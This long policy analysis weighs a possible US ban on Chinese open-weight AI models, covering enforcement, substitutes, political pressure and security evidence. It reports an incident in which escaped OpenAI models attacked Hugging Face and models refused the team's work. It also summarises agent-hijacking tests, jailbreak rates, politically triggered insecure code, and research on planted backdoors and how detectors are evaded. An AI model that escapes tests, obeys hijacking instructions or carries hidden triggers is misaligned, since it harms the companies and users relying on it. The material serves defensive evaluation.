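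Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. A model's country of origin was therefore a poor guide to whether it helped or harmed Hugging Face. But the team needed a capable model under its own control, and an equally good American open-weight model would have served as well. Because GLM will process attack commands, it could also help a criminal. Amodei rejects the July 24 letter's suggestion that broad access necessarily favors defenders, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Hugging Face, which signed that letter and whose business depends on open models, said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

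### Whether a ban could work

The developer of a closed model can cut off customers by shutting down its service, but nobody can withdraw published weights, because people have already copied the files to public repositories, file-sharing networks and private servers. Tom's Hardware points out that a company can run a downloaded model entirely offline, where regulators would struggle to detect it. Individuals could get around a block on DeepSeek's own website with a VPN, which disguises where a user is connecting from.

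Models derived from Chinese ones make a ban harder to enforce. Programmers who use Composer 2 see a product from Anysphere, an American company, but Anysphere built it from the weights of a model by Moonshot, a Chinese company. A ban that covered only the models Chinese companies release would let Anysphere carry on, along with anyone else who gave a Chinese model a little extra training and a new name. A ban that covered every descendant of Chinese weights would make Composer 2 illegal no matter how much Anysphere had changed it.

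Lawmakers could choose a middle option, such as limiting the share of a model's training that took place in China, but regulators would then depend heavily on developers' own records. Outsiders sometimes guess a model's origin from its behavior, as users did with Cognition's coding agent, but a guess is poor evidence for a penalty. The July 24 letter concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The House chairmen cite the same difficulty as a reason to act before the models spread further.

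Supporters of restrictions can reply that a ban could remove most commercial use by binding only cloud hosts, software vendors and large companies, even if it didn't reach every copy. These businesses are easy to find, and most would rather pay more for a model than knowingly break federal law. The best models' size would also make a ban easier to enforce. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so most users need a cloud company to run K3. Smaller Qwen models can run on a single good workstation, so a ban on them would depend much more on voluntary compliance.

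This reply is persuasive about commerce, but it doesn't show that a ban would achieve all of its supporters' aims. Removing Chinese models from large American companies would reduce the dependence that the House chairmen fear and keep any hidden flaws in the weights out of those companies' systems. It would do almost nothing to stop criminals or foreign governments from using the models. The more fully a ban stopped American companies from using Chinese models, the more its cost would depend on what they could use instead.

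### American substitutes

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee complained that America had no competitive open-weight model. Eleven days later, on December 1, Amazon released Ergo, which it promotes as an alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

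*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and Ergo was about six months behind. A company that had to switch from Kimi, the best Chinese model, to Ergo, the best American open one, would therefore lose about three months of progress. That would hardly matter for summarizing support calls, but it could matter for a coding agent, which may fail at a long task because of one mistake.

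Other American open models are less competitive. Raschka estimates that Ergo is ahead of all of them, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Customers had also shown little interest in them before Ergo appeared. In Menlo's survey, open models other than Llama and the Chinese ones together accounted for about 4% of open-model spending.

Prices are harder to compare. Amazon compared Ergo's cost per task with Claude's, while the July comparison of DeepSeek and Fable 5 used prices per token. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them to finish a task. Ergo is much cheaper than a leading closed model, but these figures don't show whether it is as cheap as DeepSeek or Kimi.

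Ergo weakens the claim that a ban would leave start-ups with no choice but to pay Anthropic or OpenAI. It also makes a ban less necessary, because companies may stop using Chinese models voluntarily if American ones are nearly as good and nearly as cheap. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would try to persuade companies to switch by promoting American open-source models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

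### Testing every model by the same rules

Some opponents of a ban would regulate models according to what they can do, wherever they come from. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes testing all AI models, American and Chinese, for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model would have to pass before it could enter the American market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes broader standards, which would also measure how closely a model follows a foreign adversary's ideology.

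Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that a government-supervised industry body, modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, should do the testing. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing, probably including many that companies use for routine work.

The rules would be hard to apply evenly, because a Chinese developer could publish its weights without submitting them to an American tester. The government would then have to restrict hosts and large companies, as it would under a ban. *Regulate, Don't Ban* points out that China could hardly object to such tests, because its own approval rules also cover foreign developers. The paper favors having a neutral international agency eventually do the testing. Amodei also thinks that testing would have to be global to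 be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares the danger.

Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from open-weight models, as the House committees reported of Zhipu's newest model, so a realistic test would have to examine these models without safeguards. Powerful American open models might fail that test too, while closed models with similar abilities might pass because their developers can monitor users and block dangerous requests. That result might be justified on safety grounds, but it would favor closed labs. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

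Sacks opposes both a ban and mandatory testing. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans apply for driving licences. He expects it to create long queues and put American developers at a disadvantage, because China wouldn't accept the same constraints. The House chairmen would object instead that a cheap, subsidized Chinese model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still leave American companies dependent on its developer.

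## The view that pressure will do the work of a ban

Some people close to the debate expect Washington to achieve much of the effect of a ban without imposing one. They think officials will publish warnings, threaten sanctions, restrict what the government buys and criticize companies by name until cautious businesses give up Chinese models. Some of them also seem to favor this approach.

The best-known statement of this view comes from an anonymous source familiar with government discussions, whom Axios quoted in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* on July 20, 2026. "What's actually happening is slower and more durable," the source said, pointing to purchasing rules, threats to put developers on the Entity List and public pressure on American companies that use the models. A second source described a plan to publicize possible backdoors in Chinese models while encouraging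 American open models.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser now at OpenAI, had made a similar prediction a few days earlier. Ball called the approach "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," Ball wrote, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. A bank that builds a service on Kimi can't know whether a later rule will force it to rebuild. An American model may cost more, but it doesn't carry that risk. The trade publication cloudmagazin (2026) was already advising readers in July to include this risk when comparing model prices.

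Ball would leave the largest cloud companies alone, arguing that if they stopped offering Chinese models, start-ups would move to "sketchier providers". Ball seems to be giving advice as much as making a prediction, and Ball's employer sells models that compete with the Chinese ones.

The forecast is that the government won't prohibit private use of Chinese models, but that many companies will stop using them anyway. The record so far supports the first part much better than the second.

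### Four measures that officials dropped in 2025

Axios reported that the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025 and adopted none of them.

| Measure | What it would have done | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Require a licence to export US-controlled items to several more Chinese AI labs | Not adopted |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about threats from Chinese labs | Partly revived: three agencies published an advisory in September 2026, mainly about distillation |
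| Executive order on hosting | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Not adopted |
| Supply-chain rules | Use Commerce's powers over foreign technology against Chinese open models | Not adopted |

Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four measures. Axios names only one influential opponent of regulation, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who has since left, and doesn't say which of the measures he fought. Its account of the first three rests on one anonymous source, and its account of the fourth rests on another. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered Axios' questions.

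The measures would have had very different effects. Axios writes that an Entity List entry would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which probably overstates the effect. Zhipu is already on the list, and Coinbase and Hugging Face have both used its models since it was added. Adding DeepSeek to the list would have worked mostly as a warning.

The hosting order would have been far more powerful. It would technically have permitted hosting, but no cloud company can honestly guarantee that a model with a trillion parameters contains no hidden flaw, so most hosts would probably have withdrawn Chinese models to avoid the liability. This would also have pushed start-ups toward less careful hosts, which is the problem Ball wants to avoid.

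### From the June pause to the August framework

In June 2026, Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025. Two people familiar with the matter said the Commerce Department then held off on listing them because the administration didn't want to escalate tensions with Beijing.

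*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, cites a source who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for the list, had been trying to avoid new Chinese entries since late 2025. It also cites a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who found that the department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. The pause therefore had little to do with AI in particular. It also covered chip companies, and DeepSeek benefited from a general reluctance to upset China.

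Within weeks, people in Washington were talking about tougher action. On July 8, CNBC reported that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (cited in Cooper, 2026). A week later, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) described weeks of "murmurs" about a coming White House move. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, so K3 can't have started the push, but it made the push much stronger. Axios attributes the change to the departure of Krishnan and other opponents of regulation, more powerful Chinese models, and officials' new fears about cybersecurity.

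The administration's next steps were mostly threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies that distilled American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that officials were turning to their strongest trade tools in response to fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, which have little to do with open weights. The warning could still worry American companies that need Moonshot's agreement to use K3 commercially, because sanctions could make such an agreement illegal. The only binding step that summer was the Department of Homeland Security's late-July order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, which became public only in October.

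In August the White House finished a framework under which developers of powerful closed AI models can voluntarily submit them for review before release, on agreed security terms. It doesn't cover open models. The White House didn't plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it explicitly rules out being read as a restriction on open models already released. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at the firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the use of Chinese models was "an access and procurement fight that's still being negotiated separately". The framework is good evidence that the White House didn't want to regulate open models in general, but weaker evidence about Chinese ones, because nobody had expected the Chinese developer Moonshot to volunteer for an American review.

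The advisory on distillation came out in September, and the bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress that month. The bill is close to Ball's strategy. In mid-October Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government still hadn't put the developers accused of distillation on the Entity List. Zhou expected a mixture of purchasing bans, support for American competitors and technical defenses by the labs. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, a technique that can help extract the model's reasoning.

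### The letters and the disclosure plan

Members of Congress can put pressure on a company without passing legislation. The clearest example is the letters that House chairmen sent in April and July 2026 to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Responding to a letter takes time and legal fees even if it accuses nobody of breaking a law, and the letter links the company's name to China in the press. Seven months after the first letters, the committees described the three companies' use of Chinese models in a public report.

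Other companies may have learned from the letters to keep quiet. DoorDash's co-founder had said that the company sent some tasks in an internal system through Kimi, and Airbnb's use of Qwen was well known. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers and never mentions it is much less likely to hear from Congress. This kind of pressure could make the use of Chinese models harder to track without reducing it, and difficulty tracking it is one of the committees' complaints.

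In mid-November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan and gave Airbnb as an example of a company it would cover. Officials hoped the plan, which Reuters calls a "name and shame" campaign, would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

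The plan was at an early stage. Reuters couldn't establish whether it was gaining support inside the administration or whether it would go through formal rulemaking. The published account also leaves out details that would matter to a company, including whether Anysphere's customers would have to disclose that they use the Kimi-based Composer 2 and whether one experiment by one engineer would count.

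Disclosure might not discourage use. It would embarrass companies if only a few were listed, but if hundreds of well-known companies had to post the same notice, customers might conclude that using Qwen is normal. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, welcomed the plan as "an important step" in managing the risks, and added that some risks remain when a company runs the models on its own infrastructure.

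The House report followed within days. Most of it is public, but the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee attached a classified annex, so members of Congress may have seen evidence that companies and outside critics can't assess. The disclosure plan had not yet taken effect by December 2, when the Business Software Alliance made the appeal to lawmakers that Dille reports.

### What holds the government back

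The trade truce with China is the best-documented restraint on a ban. At a summit earlier in 2026, China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The firm expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to meet as many as four times during the year. A ban on Kimi or Qwen would put the aircraft and farm purchases at risk. China also controls minerals that American carmakers, chip makers and defense companies need.

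Beijing's public threats have been vague. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that after the DeepSeek order became public, a foreign ministry spokesperson promised to "resolutely safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies". The commerce ministry then said it firmly opposed sanctions, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026). Neither statement committed China to a particular response. When a journalist asked about the June pause, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's objections to the Entity List. But experts quoted in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) called the pause, if true, a "positive signal" for relations.

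The truce hasn't stopped all new restrictions. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips on the day in November when Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of that rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The Treasury was also one of the two offices discussing disclosure. It seems willing to offend Beijing over chips while looking for a gentler way to deal with the models.

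The difference may be in who gets hurt. The chip rule mainly hurts Chinese labs and the foreign data centers that serve them, while a ban on models would hurt Airbnb, Coinbase and hundreds of start-ups. Their influential allies include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political group and became one of Trump's top donors in January, and who told journalists in July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). Others may be lobbying for a ban. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs "or their allies" had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source didn't name the labs, and Anthropic says it has never advocated such a ban.

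The administration also dislikes regulating AI, especially in ways that would help the biggest labs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials appear to worry less about Chinese competition than about a few closed labs dominating the market. The August framework is consistent with his account. But this dislike of regulation hasn't prevented every ban on Chinese technology. Earlier in 2026 the Federal Communications Commission barred imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, which was widely seen as aimed at China. Robots were an easier target because customs officers can stop them at the border and few American businesses depended on them.

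### What could still push it toward a ban

Alarm about espionage grew in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. Reuters found that the affair had fueled calls in Washington for a tougher line. It also weakened the opposition to a ban, because Huang had been one of the most visible opponents. His first post on X, in July, promoted the open letter defending open weights.

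Cyberattacks are the other main worry. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the danger could become significant once anyone can download a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, which can hack companies without human help. It also finds that nobody in Washington is pushing to ban open weights in general, and that the discussion is about Chinese models. In late July, Lawfare published a commentary predicting the end of the "golden age" of powerful open models, partly because Beijing would also grow nervous about releasing them.

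By at least one estimate, that threshold has already been crossed. In September an American developer rated Zhipu's newest model as comparable to Mythos Preview, and in the following weeks an attacker used a different Chinese model to break into South Korean banks. The administration responded by discussing a notice on company websites. That response is the strongest evidence for the first half of the forecast, because the events came close to what people had expected to trigger a ban. A similar attack on an American bank or hospital would be a much harder test of the forecast.

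### Dated forecasts

Few people have put a date or a probability on a ban. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who doubted the accusation about K3 and Fable 5, came close on July 12 in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert expected the issue to come up within six months and thought the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for open models clearly more capable than GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Lambert had also heard of a narrower executive order that would probably affect only Chinese models and government use.

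Lambert's six-month period ends in mid-January 2027, and so far the broader prediction looks wrong. Moonshot published K3's weights in July and has since released K3.1 Pro, and American companies can use both. Lambert suggested that an American company could end the crisis by releasing an open model of similar ability. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, may partly serve that purpose.

On July 15, the day before K3's release, a contract on the prediction market Polymarket that pays a dollar if the US government bans an open source AI model in 2026 traded at 17 cents, according to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026). That price implies a probability of roughly 17%. To count as a ban, the government must take formal action meant to stop the general public in the United States from getting or using such a model. An order that takes effect later would qualify,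 but a proposed rule, a disclosure rule, or a measure that removes a model from only one channel would not. The order to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies doesn't count because it doesn't apply to the public.

The price deserves almost no weight, because people had traded only about $262 on the question since it opened and the best offers to buy and sell were five cents apart. A second question, "US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model in 2026?", stood at 22% in early July on about $25 of trading, according to Orrery. Both prices also predate the July letters and the August framework.

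Bettors took more interest in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, they traded $547,000 on whether a ban on DeepSeek's models would cover most Americans by March 31 of that year, and another $162,000 on the same question with a June 30 deadline. The ban had to be legally enforceable, so an announcement alone wouldn't have counted. No such ban came by either deadline. Anyone who counted the bans on government devices would have scored both questions wrongly, and people could easily make the same mistake with the 2026 questions.

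### What would prove the forecast wrong

A final federal rule that stopped ordinary private companies from using or hosting even one Chinese developer's models would refute the first claim. A purchasing ban or a rule limited to contractors' government work would fit the forecast. The House committees' proposal to keep the models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure falls in between, because it would prohibit some private use but leave most of it alone. Neither Ball nor Axios' source set a deadline, but January 2029, when this administration leaves office, would be a fair one.

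There is already some evidence against the claim that companies will give the models up. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose by about five percentage points between early September and late November, a period that included the advisory, the DeepSeek announcement and the disclosure story. However, those figures cover users worldwide and mostly reflect developers looking for low prices, while Ball's prediction was about regulated businesses such as banks. If banks, insurers and hospitals used more Chinese models a year from now, with the threats still in place and no ban, then pressure would have failed to achieve what a ban would.

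The reports rely on anonymous sources, and officials sometimes leak a plan to build support for it and sometimes to kill it, so the reports are an uncertain guide to what the government will do. That uncertainty matters less to this forecast, because the leaks themselves put pressure on companies. A company's lawyer who reads that the Treasury may soon publish a list of users has a reason to be careful whether or not the plan survives.

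## Whether running a model on American servers removes the risk

In response to concerns about Qwen, Airbnb points out that only US-based providers run the Chinese models it uses. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, objects that some risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own infrastructure. They are talking about different risks. American servers keep a company's data away from the developer, but any hidden behavior, weak resistance to manipulation or political slant in the model remains wherever it runs. A company that controls the model does have more ways to limit the harm.

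### Data reaching China

Self-hosting removes this risk almost entirely, because model weights can't send data without other software. Even the testing plan in Just Security, which is otherwise highly critical of Chinese models, acknowledges this.

A company still has to check any code that comes with the weights, because that code can open a network connection. It also has to limit what the model can access. An agent that can read customer records and send email could be tricked into leaking those records, no matter who owns the server.

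### Hijacked agents and malicious requests

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and an agent that reads them obeys them instead of its user. CAISI explains that the agent may then steal sensitive data or run malicious code. In jailbreaking, the user is trying to make the model misbehave.

CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The assessments covered different subjects, so it is hard to track any one risk over time.

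| Published | Chinese models | Agent hijacking | Malicious requests | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 agents 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey an attacker | R1-0528 answered 94% under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No result | No result | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
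| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result | No result | No result |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 exploit-building tasks | No result |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No result | Safeguards didn't stop hacking work | No result |

Officials most often quote the 2025 figures, which come from CAISI's comparison of the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. In a simulated workplace, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore show that self-hosting doesn't remove this weakness.

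The headline figures are less useful for choosing a replacement model. "Twelve times as likely" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked, which a company needs to know. The figures also don't include separate results for gpt-oss. It was the only American model in the comparison that a company could download, so it was the natural substitute for a firm that wanted to keep its data in-house.

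The 2025 results are also a poor guide to newer Chinese models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the best of 31 public attacks for each model and situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to write new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested but fewer than the closed American ones. Its developer, Zhipu, works under the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek, so Chinese origin alone doesn't determine how easily attackers can hijack a model. American models can be hijacked too. In a contest that CAISI and UK AISI helped run, attackers hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

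CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that had a clearly criminal purpose, and the model refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and build exploits, without stating a criminal purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

In this comparison, CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with nothing added, as a self-hosting company would at first. Both setups were realistic, but the gap between the results reflects the filters as well as the models. A self-hosting company can add its own filters, let an agent read email but not send it, or require a person to approve payments. If it does none of this, it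 can be less protected than a customer of a closed model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it provides almost no information about the risks to a company that uses K3. The two institutes published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and explained that K3's hosting setup had limited which tests they could run. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

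In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. These results matter to anyone defending a network but have little bearing on where an American company should run its own copy of K3.

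### Political slant

Self-hosting also doesn't remove a model's political slant. CAISI found in 2025 that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 questions in English and Chinese, according to iHLS, a security news site.

CAISI's later result for Kimi K2 Thinking depended heavily on language. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these percentages are not comparable with its September figures.

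Just Security's article nevertheless says CAISI has found the alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in both English and Chinese. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), the CNAS assessment behind that article, makes the same claim without mentioning language. Kimi K2 Thinking is a clear counterexample. It was no more censored in Chinese than an older DeepSeek model, and CAISI described it as relatively uncensored in English.

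CAISI has published no results on political slant in its later assessments. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for ability and cost, and the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments don't cover political slant either. In August Khanna (2026), the select committee's senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda, citing reports that it had stopped publishing such findings. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study the question and publish "as appropriate". To judge how slanted the current Kimi is, a lawyer has to rely on a year-old test of an earlier model.

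How much the slant matters depends on what the model is used for. A biased view of Taiwan is unlikely to show up in summaries of refund requests, but it could easily show up in answers from a research assistant or a school tutor. The slant can also affect subjects other than China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. A company can retrain the model or block certain topics, but it then has to test whether that worked in every language its customers use.

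### Politically sensitive prompts and insecure code

The best evidence that political training can affect unrelated work comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and tested them with 121 versions of the model's instructions, some of which included a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times under each version, producing 30,250 responses per model. The phrases were irrelevant to the programming, so they should not have affected the quality of the code.

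R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no phrase was added to the instructions, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike correctly calls this a relative increase of almost 50%, but the absolute increase was about eight percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses, so 68 responses to the Tibet version were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the 19% rate.

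That difference could be partly luck, because the most extreme of 121 results will usually overstate the real effect. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), all subjects that Chinese censors care about. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after working out a full plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the full set of weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or its filters, so these refusals must come from the weights.

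The study has limits. Another language model graded the code, and its grades matched a human expert's on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. CrowdStrike published baseline rates for two Western open models but not their rates under the Tibet prompt, which would have shown how unusual R1's increase was. *SecDrift* (2026) found that naming the customer's industry had no consistent effect on how often models wrote flawed code, while the choice of model did. This suggests that background details don't usually matter much, but *SecDrift* didn't test political phrases, and R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts.

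CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment" instead, in which training a model to behave one way on a narrow subject changes its behavior elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party line, the model may have learned to associate the word "Uyghurs" with something bad, and insecure code may be a side effect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) drew a broader conclusion from the result, writing that China's top models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it." CrowdStrike's data cover only one developer's model and don't show that anyone intended the effect.

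In their April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argued that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba has to follow the same content rules as DeepSeek. That goes further than CrowdStrike, which said only that similar biases could affect other models. The committees could be right, but GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking is a reason not to assume that models under the same rules share the same flaws. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the experiment on Qwen.

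CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases as R1, and often stronger ones. This complicates any rule based on a model's origin, because a list of the model's components that named only the original American model would have missed the source of the biases.

For most companies, the 19% baseline is a bigger concern than the extra eight points, because few will ever mention Tibet to a coding assistant, while any company that accepted its work unchecked would ship vulnerable code. *SecDrift*, using a different test, found flaw rates of 11.6% to 16.1% among the models that reliably produced code. Reviewing and scanning code before release addresses flaws from any model, intentional or not.

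### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior deliberately trained into a model that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except customers whose files mention a particular defense contractor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), one of the attacks reviewed in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues used a backdoor to make a model write exploitable code. Researchers have also used a writing style and a type of sentence structure as triggers, which are much harder to search for than a particular word.

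These experiments show that a Chinese developer could plant a backdoor, but they are not evidence that one has. CAISI has not reported a backdoor in any of the models it assessed, but its tests weren't designed to find one. When the House chairmen opened their investigation in April, the House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted Moolenaar as saying that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The public evidence supports his claim if he meant weak resistance to hijacking or the side effect CrowdStrike reported, but not if he meant sabotage. In their November warning, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee made the more careful claim that ordinary evaluations may miss such behavior, but this applies to any model whose training outsiders can't examine, including American ones.

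Methods for detecting backdoors are improving. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger phrase by analyzing the model's weights without running it, and the method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a simpler technique, in which the user repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts. This exposed backdoors in five of six open-weight models, while repeating the same question worked in only one of 120 attempts.

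Neither method could show that Kimi K3 is free of backdoors. The two models in Khilar's study have fewer than 400 million parameters each, a tiny fraction of K3's size. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows about the method can train a model to defeat it. The feedback technique missed one type of model altogether. In both studies, the researchers looked for backdoors they had added to finished models. A backdoor that a developer planted during the original training might leave different traces.

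*ToxScreen* (2026) comes closer to a buyer's position, because it assumes that the investigator has the weights but not the training data. Testing a list of candidate phrases could reveal the trigger, but only if the list included the right phrase and the investigator knew what bad behavior to look for. Three methods that searched without a list never found the trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which an investigator could easily mistake for a backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) adds that most existing detectors look for narrow, explicit triggers and do badly when the planted behavior is misinformation.

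Self-hosting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The developer can't alter a downloaded copy or send it a trigger directly, so the trigger would have to arrive in ordinary material, such as an email or a web page, or be something the company was bound to mention. The company can also cut the server off from the internet so that a triggered model can't send out what it finds. Disconnecting the server would do little against a backdoor that makes the model write subtly flawed code, because the company itself would take that code off the server and use it.

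### What would settle the question

Repeated public tests could resolve most of the dispute about hijacking, slant and insecure code. Testers would need to run the same tests on every major release, including American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, and publish how often each attack succeeded. They would need to test each model as downloaded and with the filters a sensible company would add. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week and covered one subject, so running a full set of tests in three days would take many more staff.

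Access to a model's training data would help investigators find backdoors, because they could search it for suspicious examples, but no leading Chinese developer is likely to open its data to American inspectors. The distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI described in September makes a model's training history even harder to trace. American open-weight developers don't fully describe their data either, so requiring complete training records would also exclude many of their models.

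A confirmed backdoor would change the debate most. An accuser would have to publish the trigger, and other researchers would have to reproduce the harmful result with the same weights and rule out an accident of the kind CrowdStrike suspects. An arbitrary string of characters that reliably made a model insert one particular security hole would be hard to explain as an accident. Remler also proposes a classified program at the Energy Department to attack Chinese models and look for weaknesses. If that program found a trigger, the government could convince companies by publishing it, because they could test it on their own copies of the model.

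## Whether the law allows a ban on private use

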